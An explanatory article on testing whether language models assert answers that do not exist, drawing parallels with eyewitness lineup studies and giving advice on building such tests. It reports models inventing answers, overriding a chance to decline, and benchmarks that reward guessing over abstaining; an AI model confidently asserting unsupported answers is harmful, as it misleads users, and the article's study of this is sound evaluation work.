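# Measuring language models' tendency to assert answers that do not exist

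## What it means to give an answer that does not exist

A language model is a computer program that replies to text with text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People question these models much as they would a reference book, and most tests of the models are designed as if every question has a right answer. But some questions can't be answered correctly because the right option is missing from the list, the document provided does not contain the answer, or the thing asked about never existed. Language models often answer such questions anyway, and researchers have built various tests to measure how often.

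The form of the question strongly affects what such a test can show. Here is an invented question about metals in four forms. There is no metal called tarvenium.

| Form | What the respondent reads |
|---|---|
| Right option present | Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature: mercury, iron, copper or tin? |
| Right option removed, pick demanded | Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature: iron, copper or tin? You must pick one. |
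| Right option removed, declining allowed | Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature: iron, copper, tin or none of the above? |
| Open question about an invented thing | At what temperature does the metal tarvenium melt? |

If mercury is one of the options, a model that picks it has either learned the fact or guessed correctly, and a random guess would be correct one time in four. Picking iron suggests a gap in knowledge or a misreading of the question.

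If mercury is removed from a list of metals and a model is told to pick the one that is liquid at room temperature, any metal it picks is wrong. Tin is perhaps the least bad choice, since it melts at about 232 °C while iron and copper need more than 1,000 °C, so a model that picks tin may be ranking the options sensibly. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models may answer multiple-choice questions (MCQA) in this way. A pick of tin therefore doesn't show whether the model would have rejected every option if it could. A model that disobeys the instruction and replies that none of the metals is liquid has at least detected that the correct answer is missing.

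When "none of the above" is an option, picking tin is an avoidable error. The model may lack the fact about mercury, or it may have the fact and pick tin anyway. The model's answer to a version that lists mercury helps to distinguish these explanations. When mercury is not listed, "none of the above" is the correct answer, but a model that habitually chooses the last option would give it too.

Tarvenium does not exist, so any melting point a model gives for it is made up. The model should say something like "I know of no such metal", but the question makes that reply harder to give because it presupposes that the metal exists.

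An *absent-answer item* is a test question with no correct answer among the options, in the given document, or in the world. A *present-answer item* is a matched question that has a correct answer, such as the earlier list with mercury restored or the melting-point question asked about tin. In *forced choice*, the tester tells the respondent to pick one of the options and offers no way to decline. In *non-forced choice*, the respondent may pick an option or decline, for example with "none of the above". The *false answer rate* is the share of absent-answer items on which the respondent picks or states an answer. Under forced choice, this rate measures obedience more than judgement, because it approaches 100% for any respondent that follows instructions.

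A model can look quite different on the same list depending on whether it is allowed to decline. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports a test with lists that contained no correct choice. When the models had to pick an option, their mean confidence ran from 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages. When "none of the above" was added, they chose it for 79% to 88% of the HotpotQA lists made up of the question's own wrong options. So a model can be fairly confident in a forced pick and still reject the list if allowed to. But models may also pick a wrong option when they could decline. On lists from European Court of Human Rights cases, they chose "none of the above" only 7% to 37% of the time.

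### Where the answer is missing from

A question can be valid even when its correct answer is missing from the options. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took ten-option mathematics questions from an exam-style test called MMLU-Pro, deleted the correct option and left the rest unchanged. A capable model can still work out the solution and find that none of the remaining options matches it. A remaining option may be the deleted answer in another notation, so Kim and Jung filtered their questions for such cases.

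In other tests, the answer is missing from a document that the tester supplies. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two such datasets. SQuAD 2.0 pairs passages with questions that they seem to answer but do not, and MuSiQue has questions that need several documents, one of which is removed. The document can also be just the user's message. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner quotes a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but does not state the dog's weight.

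A factually correct reply to a question about a document can still be wrong if the document doesn't support it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imagined document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document, the reply "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document. If the document named no city, "Paris" would be a false answer in the sense used here, because the question was about the document.

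Last, the answer may be missing from the world. Either the thing does not exist, like the Hong Kong bookstore "Storyhouse" that Bang and colleagues ask about, or it exists but nobody has the answer, as with the open questions in KUQ, another collection that Nguyen and colleagues use. This kind of absence is the hardest to establish. A model working without a search engine has no list to check and no passage to read through. It can go only by whether what it learned contains any trace of the thing, and a real but obscure thing leaves hardly more trace than an invented one. Test builders face a similar difficulty. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) treat a made-up term as non-existent if it never occurs in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but concede that a few of these terms may name real concepts.

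Some questions that a model ought to decline fall under none of these headings. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions that call for *abstention*, meaning any response that does not answer directly, into six overlapping groups. Questions with no agreed answer and questions built on a false premise lack an answer in the world, and questions with an underspecified context lack one in the text. The other three groups are questions that depend on personal viewpoint, questions that leave unclear what the user wants, and questions about events after the model's training, where a right answer exists but the model's information may be out of date.

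### False answers and hallucination

The usual word for made-up output is "hallucination", and it covers more than false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods in general. The paper's first example asks for Adam Kalai's birthday and requests a reply only if the date is known. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai does have a birthday, in autumn, so the question is a present-answer item and the three dates are ordinary wrong answers. The paper's question about how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" also has an answer, and the model's replies of 2 or 3 in ten trials are ordinary wrong answers too.

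Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. Bang and colleagues define it as inconsistency with the model's training data or input and treat factual accuracy separately, so a model that faithfully repeats outdated information makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) presents a scheme that counts departures from real-world facts as hallucination, along with departures from the input or the user's instructions. The dispute hardly matters for questions about invented things, because a made-up description of tarvenium is a hallucination under either definition. Jung and Gonen can therefore count any information about a non-existent concept as hallucination without checking whether the details are correct. A forced choice of tin is a false answer by definition, but it seems odd to call it a hallucination when the tester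 demanded a choice.

A model with a false answer rate of zero could still hallucinate, because a reply that declines to answer can include false claims about related matters. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined to describe an invented concept and found such claims in 17.2% of them.

### The opposite error

A respondent can also err by declining a present-answer item, which is *over-declining*. The literature has several names for each error. Bang and colleagues call false answers "false acceptance", Nguyen and colleagues call them "false commitment", and Jung and Gonen call them "hallucination". Kim and Jung call them "invalid forced-choice responses", which is confusing because their models were free to abstain. Over-declining is also called "false refusal", "false abstention" or "over-abstention".

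A false answer rate means very little without present-answer items. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would give no false answers on a test of 100 absent-answer items, which is a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues make the same point when they note that a model of this kind never errs. The program would also decline 100 matched present-answer items, so adding them would show that it cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, which the original test could not show.

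Real tests have the same weakness. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a 100-item test on which the model should decline every item, so the share of correct replies equals the share of refusals. In the paper's separate 50-item evaluation, which includes some answerable questions, an instruction that reduced false answers to zero on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also led those models to decline 10% of the answerable items.

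A model that rarely accepts invented names can also decline many questions that have answers. Bang and colleagues tested models from 2024 on invented names and on short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 13% of the invented names as real, against 42% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions and answered only 9% correctly, while GPT-4o declined 4% and answered 53% correctly. A ranking by invented names alone would put the small model well ahead. The two sets of questions are not matched, since the first asks for general information about things such as species, medicines and shops, and the second asks for precise and sometimes obscure facts. The figures are therefore better evidence of the trade-off's direction than of its size. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with common real ones from the same sources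 and similarly found that the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

Over-declining is sometimes reasonable. A model that does not know an answer is right to say so, but the response still counts as over-declining if the item has an answer. The label does not record why the model declined.

### Not knowing, and being too ready to answer

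Two causes of false answers call for different remedies. A respondent may be unable to tell questions that have an answer from questions that do not, or it may tell them apart quite well but still answer on the slightest hint that an answer exists. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) make a similar distinction between a model that hallucinates because it lacks the relevant knowledge and one that does so because its threshold for asserting things is too low.

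Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 absent-answer items, so their false answer rates are identical. The first also answers 40 of 100 present-answer items, so whether it answers is unrelated to whether an answer exists. Making it more cautious would only replace false answers with over-declining. The second answers 98 of 100 present-answer items. It separates the two kinds of item fairly well, and a little more caution might remove many of its false answers with little added over-declining. Psychologists call the ability to tell the items apart *discriminability* and the readiness to answer *response bias*, and standard formulas estimate both from the rates at which a model answers each kind of item.

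The two properties can change separately in practice. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks, hold back when they should. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, the ability to tell when to act and when to hold back barely changed, while the bias toward acting grew.

A simpler explanation is that the models don't know the subject matter, but Kim and Jung designed their test to exclude most such cases. They asked a model each original question several times and kept only the questions it got right every time. Then they removed the correct option, told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and warned it of a penalty for wrong picks. GPT-5 still picked one of the remaining options in 10.2% of its replies, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. A few of these picks may come from ambiguous options that the filtering missed. But ignorance of the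 mathematics is a poor explanation for most of them, because the models had repeatedly solved the same problems when the correct option was listed.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. They examined ten fairly small models just before each wrote its first word, and compared how strongly the model leaned toward starting an answer and toward starting a refusal. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one produced the stronger leaning toward answering 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. The models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Because the leanings do not separate the two kinds of question cleanly, a stricter threshold for answering would not fix the whole problem. However, a small classifier that read selected internal components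 of the models chose correctly between answering and refusing 12.2 percentage points more often. This favours the control account, because the models evidently contained some information about whether a question had an answer, and it did not reach their output.

Kalai and colleagues suggest a reason why models might answer too readily. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

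Eyewitnesses face the same problem when the police show them a lineup that does not include the culprit. The only right response is to reject everyone, even if one face closely resembles the person they remember. *The importance of decision bias for predicting eyewitness lineup choices* (Baldassari, Kantner and Lindsay, 2019) therefore measures a witness's tendency to choose someone when no familiar face is present separately from their skill at recognising a familiar face.

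## Eyewitness experiments on people who choose when the culprit is absent

In a photo lineup, a witness looks at several faces and says which, if any, is the culprit's. One face belongs to the suspect. The others belong to *fillers*, people who roughly fit the culprit's description but whom the police know to be innocent. The police don't know whether the suspect is guilty, so they can't tell whether a witness who picks him is right.

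Psychologists avoid this problem by staging the crime themselves. Volunteers watch a short video of, say, a burglary, then do something unrelated for a few minutes or go home for a couple of days before looking at a lineup, often of six photographs. A *target-present lineup* includes the culprit. In a *target-absent lineup*, an innocent person who resembles the culprit replaces him as the suspect, and the five fillers stay the same. The volunteer can pick a face or reject the whole lineup. A target-absent lineup is therefore an absent-answer item with faces as the options and non-forced choice.

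Only target-absent lineups clearly show how ready a witness is to choose. Suppose two witnesses remember nothing of the crime, and one always picks a face at random while the other always rejects the lineup. Over many target-present lineups of six, the first would pick the culprit about 17% of the time and the second never would, so the first would seem to have the better memory. On target-absent lineups, the first would be wrong every time, because the correct response is to reject the lineup.

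How often people choose from a target-absent lineup depends on their memory as well as their readiness to choose, because someone who remembers the culprit well can more easily see that nobody in the lineup matches him. Experimenters therefore also measure how well people recognise faces they have seen, and mathematical models of lineup decisions can separate memory from readiness more exactly.

### Early signs of a stable tendency

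The first proposal for identifying witnesses who choose too readily was for police to start by showing them a "blank" lineup, one without the culprit. *Predicting Lineup Identifications*, a 2013 University of Victoria master's thesis by Baldassari, traces the idea to Brown, Deffenbacher and Sturgill, who suggested it in 1977. When Wells tested it in 1984, witnesses who picked someone from the blank lineup were more likely than the rest to pick a wrong face from a later lineup that also lacked the culprit, and less likely to identify the suspect. But Wells concluded that these witnesses also had poorer memories of the culprit, so the blank lineup did not measure readiness to choose alone. Palmer, Brewer and Weber found a weaker effect when they repeated the experiment in 2012.

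A blank lineup gives one observation per witness, while a recognition test gives dozens. In an *old/new recognition test*, people study a series of faces, then see those faces mixed with new ones and call each face old or new. People differ widely in how familiar a face must seem before they call it old, and this difference is called response bias.

Researchers usually report the link between such a test and a lineup as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. *Two Approaches to Assessing Eyewitness Accuracy*, a doctoral dissertation (Baldassari, 2017), lists two samples from Hosch's 1994 work in which people tried to pick out the experimenter who had instructed them. Lineup accuracy correlated with response bias on a face test at 0.50 in one sample and 0.28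 in the other, and with discriminability at −0.07 and −0.21. This suggests that readiness to choose mattered more than skill at telling faces apart, but each sample had fewer than 40 people, so the correlations could vary widely by chance.

Justin Kantner and Stephen Lindsay then ran a larger experiment, which Baldassari describes in the thesis. Their 65 participants took an old/new test with faces, watched five crime videos, took a second old/new test with words, and looked at five six-person lineups, four of them without the culprit. People who called faces "old" more readily also picked more people from the lineups. The correlation between strictness on the face test and the number of picks was −0.30, so the face test accounted for about 9% of the variation in lineup choices.

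The test with words gave −0.24, nearly as strong. Memory for words has little to do with skill at recognising faces, so this result is hard to explain unless people have a general readiness to say "yes, I have seen this" across different tasks. However, it comes from one modest sample. The thesis cites a 2012 paper for the experiment. The dissertation cites a 2014 paper for what appears to be the same result and gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.06 to 0.50.

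### From four trick pairs to thirty

Baldassari wanted a test that looked more like a lineup and adapted one from the memory researcher Larry Jacoby. Jacoby showed people pairs of words and asked which word they had studied, but occasionally both words were new. Baldassari used faces instead. A pair with one studied face is a present-answer item and measures recognition, while a pair of new faces is an absent-answer item, in effect a target-absent lineup of two.

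In the first of the thesis's four experiments, 60 students watched five crime videos, studied 40 photographs of men, and then saw 40 pairs of faces. Four were trick pairs, in which both faces were new. The students had to pick a face from every pair, and the instructions did not mention that both might be new. Everyone therefore gave a false answer on all four trick pairs, so Baldassari had to use the students' confidence in those picks instead of the number of false answers. Confidence correlated with lineup accuracy at only −0.18. The thesis marks this correlation as statistically significant, but with 60 people it falls short of the usual threshold.

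The second experiment, with 53 students, added a "Neither" button and a warning that some pairs would contain no studied face. People could now differ in how many of these trick pairs they rejected, which made the false answer rate worth measuring, but these rejections did not predict their rejections of lineups (*r* = 0.01). Baldassari thought that people might not see the likeness between the two tasks, so in the third experiment he told 50 students that the pairs were "mini-lineups", some without a culprit, and that their answers would be used to predict how they did on the full lineups. The correlation was −0.006.

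The fourth experiment tested 65 people online with 60 pairs, 30 of which were trick pairs. People who rejected more of the trick pairs also tended to reject more of the target-absent lineups, which did not include the culprit (a correlation of 0.45). According to the thesis's counts, participants picked someone from 218 of the 325 target-absent lineups, or 67%.

A score based on four trick pairs is mostly luck. It can take only five values, so one click moves it by 25 percentage points, compared with about three when there are 30 pairs. The thesis measures reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates from 0 to 1 how consistently the items of a test rank the same people. For the trick pairs, alpha was 0.40 in the second experiment, 0.31 in the third and 0.91 in the fourth. A standard formula relating reliability to test length predicts that going from 4 to 30 pairs would raise the first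 two values to 0.83 and 0.77, so length alone accounts for most of the improvement.

Low reliability also limits how large a correlation can appear. If *R* is the correlation that two perfectly reliable measures would show, the one that an experimenter can expect to observe is

observed *r* = *R* × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

In the third experiment the reliabilities were 0.31 for the pairs and 0.20 for the lineups. Even if both tasks measured exactly the same readiness to choose (*R* = 1), the expected correlation would have been only about 0.25, and 50 people are too few to detect that dependably. The two failures with a "Neither" button are therefore weak evidence against a link. In the fourth experiment the same calculation gives a maximum expected correlation of about 0.52. This was limited by the reliability of the lineups, which was still only 0.30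 because there were just five per person.

Baldassari also changed several other things in the fourth experiment, so the thesis cannot show how much of the success came from the extra pairs. The experiment used new videos with middle-aged culprits, so that participants would not confuse them with the student faces in the pairs. It also added women's faces and recruited participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, instead of using students, as the earlier experiments had.

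### The Lineup Skills Test

The 2019 paper on decision bias calls the longer procedure the Lineup Skills Test. Participants study 30 faces for one second each. After a five-minute break, they see 60 pairs of faces and click "Left", "Neither" or "Right". Half of the pairs contain a studied face. The faces have neutral expressions in the study phase and smile in the test, so participants have to recognise the person, not just the picture.

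The analysis of the paper's first experiment covered 185 people recruited on Mechanical Turk and excluded those who had skipped or barely watched the videos. Participants saw five crime clips from British television dramas, took the test, and then looked at five lineups, which were all target-absent for 91 people and all target-present for the other 94. People who rejected more pairs of new faces also tended to reject more target-absent lineups, with a correlation of 0.45.

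In the second experiment, 221 students watched the videos in a laboratory, came back two days later for the lineups, and took the Lineup Skills Test last. This was closer to police practice, since the police often cannot arrange a lineup on the day of the crime and would not want to show a witness dozens of strange faces beforehand. The correlation for target-absent lineups was 0.42. Neither the delay nor the change of order had much effect.

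The test was better at predicting who would accuse an innocent person than who would recognise the culprit. Skill, measured as accuracy on pairs that contained a studied face, correlated with identifying the culprit in target-present lineups at only 0.22 in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second.

Two other correlations from the first experiment help show what the trick pairs measure. People who over-declined, by answering "Neither" to pairs that did contain a studied face, were also more likely to reject target-absent lineups, and this was the strongest correlation (*r* = 0.58). A general reluctance to choose explains this better than good memory does, because people who rejected the lineups thanks to good memory should have over-declined less than others. The same reluctance has a drawback, because people who rejected more pairs of new faces also rejected more target-present lineups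 (*r* = 0.29) and so let more culprits go.

### A weaker link with new faces

In a dissertation, Baldassari tried to strengthen the test but got weaker results. Across three studies, 583 students took part, and 307 of them saw target-absent lineups. The videos were the same as before, but the pairs used new faces. The earlier test had used white faces from a university photograph collection. The new set showed 200 people aged 18 to 89, including people of African, South Asian and European descent. Baldassari also paired people who fitted the same description, as police do when they choose fillers, expecting these pairs to provoke the kind of mistake that people make on a real lineup.

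The table lists the correlations between rejecting pairs of new faces and rejecting target-absent lineups, alongside those from the 2019 paper. All participants could decline to choose a face.

| Experiment | People shown target-absent lineups | Pairs of new faces | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper, Experiment 1 | 91 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| 2019 paper, Experiment 2 | 115 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
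| Baldassari, Study 1 | 95 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.46 |
| Baldassari, Study 2 | 113 | 50 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Baldassari, Study 3 | 99 | about 40 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

The average correlation across the three dissertation studies, weighted by sample size, is about 0.24. In the 2019 paper, which pooled its two experiments with two pilot studies, it was 0.43. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide between samples of this size. The dissertation's tests also had more absent-answer pairs than the earlier ones, so adding pairs does little to improve prediction once the score on them is reliable. Prediction is then limited by having only five lineups and by how closely the two tasks resemble each other.

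Baldassari suspected that the new faces had weakened the correlation, since people can remember a face in a varied set by some distinctive feature without taking in the whole of it. The students, most of them white, did better on pairs of Black faces than on pairs of white ones. This reverses the well-established finding that people recognise faces of their own race more easily, and suggests that some faces stood out too much. Baldassari also noted that scores on the pairs of new faces varied less between people than in the earlier experiments, which would shrink a correlation. That explanation is only partly convincing, since scores in two of the four earlier samples varied about as little. In the second study, which had the weakest result, the students also filled in long personality questionnaires before the lineups, which may have tired or distracted them.

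For the third study, Baldassari removed the 20 pairs with the most extreme results and asked students to judge whether each face was older or younger than 30 as they studied it, to encourage them to look at the face as a whole. The correlation for target-absent lineups recovered to 0.33. But the correlation between recognition skill and identifying the culprit in target-present lineups fell to 0.11, from 0.26 and 0.22 in the first two studies.

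The second study also made a small comparison of free and forced choice. After the students had finished the lineups, Baldassari told them that people sometimes reject a lineup despite having a hunch, then had them repeat the same lineups with instructions to pick someone every time. Of the 89 students with target-present lineups, 37 identified one more culprit than before and 36 had the same score. Some of the gains must be lucky guesses, since a random pick from six faces is right one time in six. Others probably came from students who had half-recognised the culprit and held back, which would mean that people who reject a lineup do not always lack a memory of the culprit. Recognition skill correlated slightly more strongly with the forced picks (0.27) than with the free ones (0.22).

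### Multiple-choice questions about a crime

In *Using the regulation of accuracy to study performance*, Luna and Martín-Luengo (2017) used multiple-choice questions instead of faces, which makes their experiments the closest human counterpart to the tests that researchers give language models. In the first experiment, 68 students at a Turkish university watched a three-minute film clip of a bank robbery, without sound, and answered 28 questions with five options each. Half of the questions lacked the right option. For example, one question asked what kind of gloves the robber wore, and when the right answer, latex gloves, was missing, cotton gloves replaced it. The students knew that the right option could be missing, and were asked to imagine that a policeman had written the options without knowing what happened in the bank.

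For each question, the student picked one option and rated the chance that it was right, then picked three options and rated the chance that the right one was among them. The student then decided which of these two answers to give, and whether to report it or leave the question unanswered. The experiment therefore recorded both what students picked when they had to choose and whether they would report an answer when they could withhold it. Finally, students who were certain that they knew the answer and that it was not listed could write it down.

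People partly sensed when the right option was missing. They were less confident in their single pick, preferred the vaguer three-option answer more often, and withheld more answers. Their confidence fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large drop, while withholding rose by a little over half as much. The second experiment, with 51 people in Portugal and a slideshow about the discovery of a body, had much the same results.

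People were completely certain of some false answers. Luna and Martín-Luengo counted the cases in which someone gave a single option, rated it 100% likely to be right and chose to report it. Questions with no right option accounted for 102 of the 361 such answers (28%) in the first experiment and 17 of 106 (16%) in the second. People gave fully confident answers to roughly 13% of the absent-answer questions and 28% of the present-answer ones in the first experiment, and to roughly 3% and 15% in the second. The questions in the second experiment were harder, and people were less sure of themselves throughout.

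These rates leave out some of the clearest successes. In the first experiment, students wrote in their own answer for 16% of the absent-answer questions and 4% of the others. The researchers discarded all of these responses because someone who is sure that the right option is missing may click on the remaining options at random. The experiments also provide little evidence about stable differences between people. In the second experiment, 72% of those who gave any fully confident answers gave them only to questions that had a right option, but many of these people gave just one or two such answers.

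### Innocent people who look like the culprit

How often people choose wrongly also depends on how tempting the wrong options are. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) studied one way police may now create very tempting ones, in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Face-recognition software compares a security-camera picture with a large collection of photographs and returns the closest match, whom the police may then put in a lineup. If the culprit is not in the collection, the closest match is an innocent person, who is likely to resemble the culprit more closely when the collection is larger.

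The participants were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. To learn a man's face, they held one photograph of him and sorted eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other people, until they got it right. A minute later they saw a lineup of six photographs, one at a time. In the target-absent lineups, the innocent suspect was the software's closest match from a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The five fillers were the same each time and only moderately similar to the man the students had learned.

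Students picked the innocent suspect in 8% of lineups when he came from the collection of 500, 9% when he came from the collection of 5,000, and 20% when he came from the largest collection. The 20% is based on 21 picks in 104 lineups, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of lineups from which students picked anyone rose from about 40% with the smallest collection to 62% with the largest. A single convincing look-alike therefore led students to choose someone almost as often as they did when the culprit was present (70%).

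The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Argueta and colleagues asked students who picked someone to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The averages were 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2, from the smallest collection to the largest, and 7.5 when the culprit was present. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest collection than with the middle one, but not significantly higher than with the smallest. The averages also include picks of fillers, so they don't show how confident students were when they picked the look-alike. Students who rejected a lineup were about equally confident in every condition, with averages near 7.

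This experiment kept the fillers fixed and changed only the suspect's likeness to the culprit. Argueta and colleagues cite work by Bergold and Heaton on large photograph collections as a source of fillers, which describes a different problem. If the fillers resemble the suspect too closely, witnesses pick fillers more often. That error is less dangerous for a real suspect, because the police already know that a filler is innocent. Both effects mean that a comparison of people's readiness to choose must give everyone equally tempting wrong options, since a high false answer rate may otherwise reflect the lineup more than the witness.

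### How stable the tendency is, and how little it predicts

The human experiments give fair support to the idea that some people choose more readily than others across memory tasks. The link between trick pairs and lineups appeared in students and online workers, and with both older and newer sets of faces. The underlying tendency may also be stronger than the correlations suggest. Baldassari estimated in the thesis that the fourth experiment's two measures would correlate at 0.88 if both were perfectly reliable. But this estimate corrects for the lineup score's reliability, which was only 0.30, and a small error in a figure that low would change the result a great deal.

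There is less support for calling the tendency a lasting trait. In all of Baldassari's experiments, people did the lineups and the face test in the same session, so a passing mood or that day's strategy could have affected both. From the thesis's third experiment onwards, participants were also told that the face test was meant to measure their skill as eyewitnesses, which may have led them to treat the two tasks alike. Tests given weeks apart, without that hint, would be better evidence. Baldassari reports that Kantner and Lindsay found consistent differences in response bias across faces, words and paintings and across testing contexts, which supports the idea of a trait. But those were all recognition tests, and only the lineup results bear on what a witness would do.

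The test is a weak predictor. A correlation of 0.43 means that it accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how many target-absent lineups they reject, and the dissertation's average of 0.24 means about 6%. These figures come from five lineups per person, whereas most real witnesses see one. The 2019 paper therefore analyzed the first lineup alone for 347 people whose first lineup was target-absent. The 189 who picked someone had correctly rejected an average of 50% of the pairs of new faces, compared with 60% for the 158 who rejected the lineup.

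The scores of the two groups overlap heavily. If one person were drawn at random from each group, guessing that the lower scorer had made the false identification would be right roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 2019 paper suggests that a better version of the test could one day help to weigh testimony, by giving more weight to identifications from witnesses who rarely choose and to rejections from witnesses who often do. In the dissertation, Baldassari concluded that the test did not yet explain enough of the difference between witnesses to be presented to the police or a court.

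## How to build and score a test with absent answers

A tester can give a language model hundreds of absent-answer items, whereas an eyewitness can view only a few lineups in one sitting. Starting a new conversation for each item keeps earlier items from influencing later ones. The harder parts are making sure the answers are really absent and deciding how to score the replies.

### Writing matched pairs

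The usual approach is to take a question that has an answer and make the smallest change that removes the answer. *AgentAbstain* does this with 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. Each pair has a task that the agent should carry out and a copy that it should not, because of a single change such as a missing detail in the request or a missing tool. If an agent behaves differently on the two versions, the change is the likely reason.

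In a choice test, the smallest change is to swap the right option for another wrong one. Deleting it without a replacement would also shorten the list, and a difference between the versions could then come from the length. But even a swap leaves a possible clue. The right option may be a more striking word than its replacement, and a model might respond to the word without checking whether it fits the question. Crossing two questions with two lists removes this clue, as in these invented items:

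| Question | Mercury, iron, copper | Tin, iron, copper |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature? | Mercury | No answer |
| Which of these metals has the chemical symbol Sn? | No answer | Tin |

Each question and each list appears once with an answer and once without, so neither one alone predicts whether an answer exists.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to test whether models know when to use a tool. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while a dehumidifier does the opposite. Pairing each device with each room gives four questions, all of which require knowing what each device does and what each room needs. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model* (Winter, Menne and colleagues, 2022) does something similar with faces. The researchers filmed the same staged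 assault twice with different actors, and the attackers in one film served as the innocent suspects for people who had watched the other.

A tester can also train a simple program to guess from the wording alone which items have an answer. If the program succeeds, a language model might also be able to guess this from the wording. Dong and colleagues trained such a program, and it did no better than chance on situations with tools that were not in its training data.

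### Making sure that the answer is absent

How to verify that an answer is missing depends on where it is missing from. If it is missing from a list of options, someone who has not seen the answer key can solve the question and check that no option matches the result, even in other words or units. If it is missing from a document, a reader should look for passages that imply the answer without stating it. If the question is about an invented thing, a search for that thing should cover other spellings of its name and other languages.

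*AgentAbstain* uses language models to write tasks in pairs, with one version on which an agent should act and one on which it should hold back. As an extra check on the second version, a model from a different family looks for reasons why the agent could properly act after all. For the first version, a program runs the task from start to finish to confirm that it can be done. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs and judged 96, 94 and 98 of them to be well designed.

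A few faulty items matter most when the models are good. If 4% of the absent-answer items do have an answer, a perfect model will show a false answer rate of 4%, about the same as a worse model that declined the faulty items but made real errors on a similar number of others. The absent-answer items that the best models answered are therefore worth rereading.

### Choosing the wrong options

As with the look-alike faces in lineups, a fair comparison needs equally tempting fillers for every model. The number of fillers matters too, because an equally careful respondent will pick one more often when there are more of them. If each filler independently has a 10% chance of seeming good enough to pick, a respondent would pick one on 19% of absent-answer items that have two options, 41% of those with five and 65% of those with ten.

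Correcting for this with a formula is hard. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of fillers in photo lineups and how closely they resembled the suspect. Adding fillers made it harder for witnesses to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones when the fillers looked very like the suspect, but easier when they looked unlike him. Neither of two competing theories of lineup decisions predicted this pattern. Until someone finds a theory that does, testers should keep the number of options and their plausibility constant.

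A small forced-choice pilot can show how plausible the fillers are. If nearly every model picks the same filler from an absent-answer list, that filler may be a defensible answer. A filler that no model picks effectively shortens the list.

### Mixing, instructions and order

Present-answer and absent-answer items should appear in random order and in roughly equal numbers, so that "none of these" is right about half the time. The instructions should say that some questions have no answer. Winter and colleagues told participants to identify the culprit if he was present and to reject the lineup if he was not, and did not tell them how many lineups would follow.

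If the instructions mention how common absent answers are, every model must receive the same figure. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% made the models more inclined to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the stated share.

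The order of the options can matter even more. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model, labelled 89% of Laubrock's short chat messages as AI-written when the two possible answers appeared in one order in the prompt, and 0% when the order was reversed. Testers should therefore rotate the options, including the option to decline. "None of these" is better than "none of the above" because it still makes sense at the top of a list. With three metals and "none of these", four rotations put each choice in each position once. Both versions of a pair should go through the same rotations.

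### Deciding what counts as an answer

Models often hedge, so the tester needs to decide how to score hedged replies before seeing any. For example, a question might ask which of tin, iron and copper is liquid at room temperature. "Probably tin, though I'm not certain" picks an option and should count as an answer. "None of them, though tin melts most easily" declines to pick one. "Mercury" ignores the list but shows that the model detected that the right option was missing, so it makes sense to count it as declining.

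*AgentAbstain* counts an agent as abstaining only if it ends by explicitly refusing or asking for clarification. Stopping silently halfway does not count, and neither does carrying out the action while expressing doubts.

Automatic scoring of open answers needs checking by hand. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, compared 1,200 of a scoring program's decisions with human judgement. The false-match rate (wrong answers accepted) was 1.3%, but the missed-match rate (correct answers rejected) was 30.1%. Most missed matches came from incomplete lists of acceptable answers and from wordy replies.

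### A worked example

Suppose two language models, A and B, take a test with two options per item and a way to decline. The test has 200 present-answer items and 200 absent-answer items. All figures in this example are invented.

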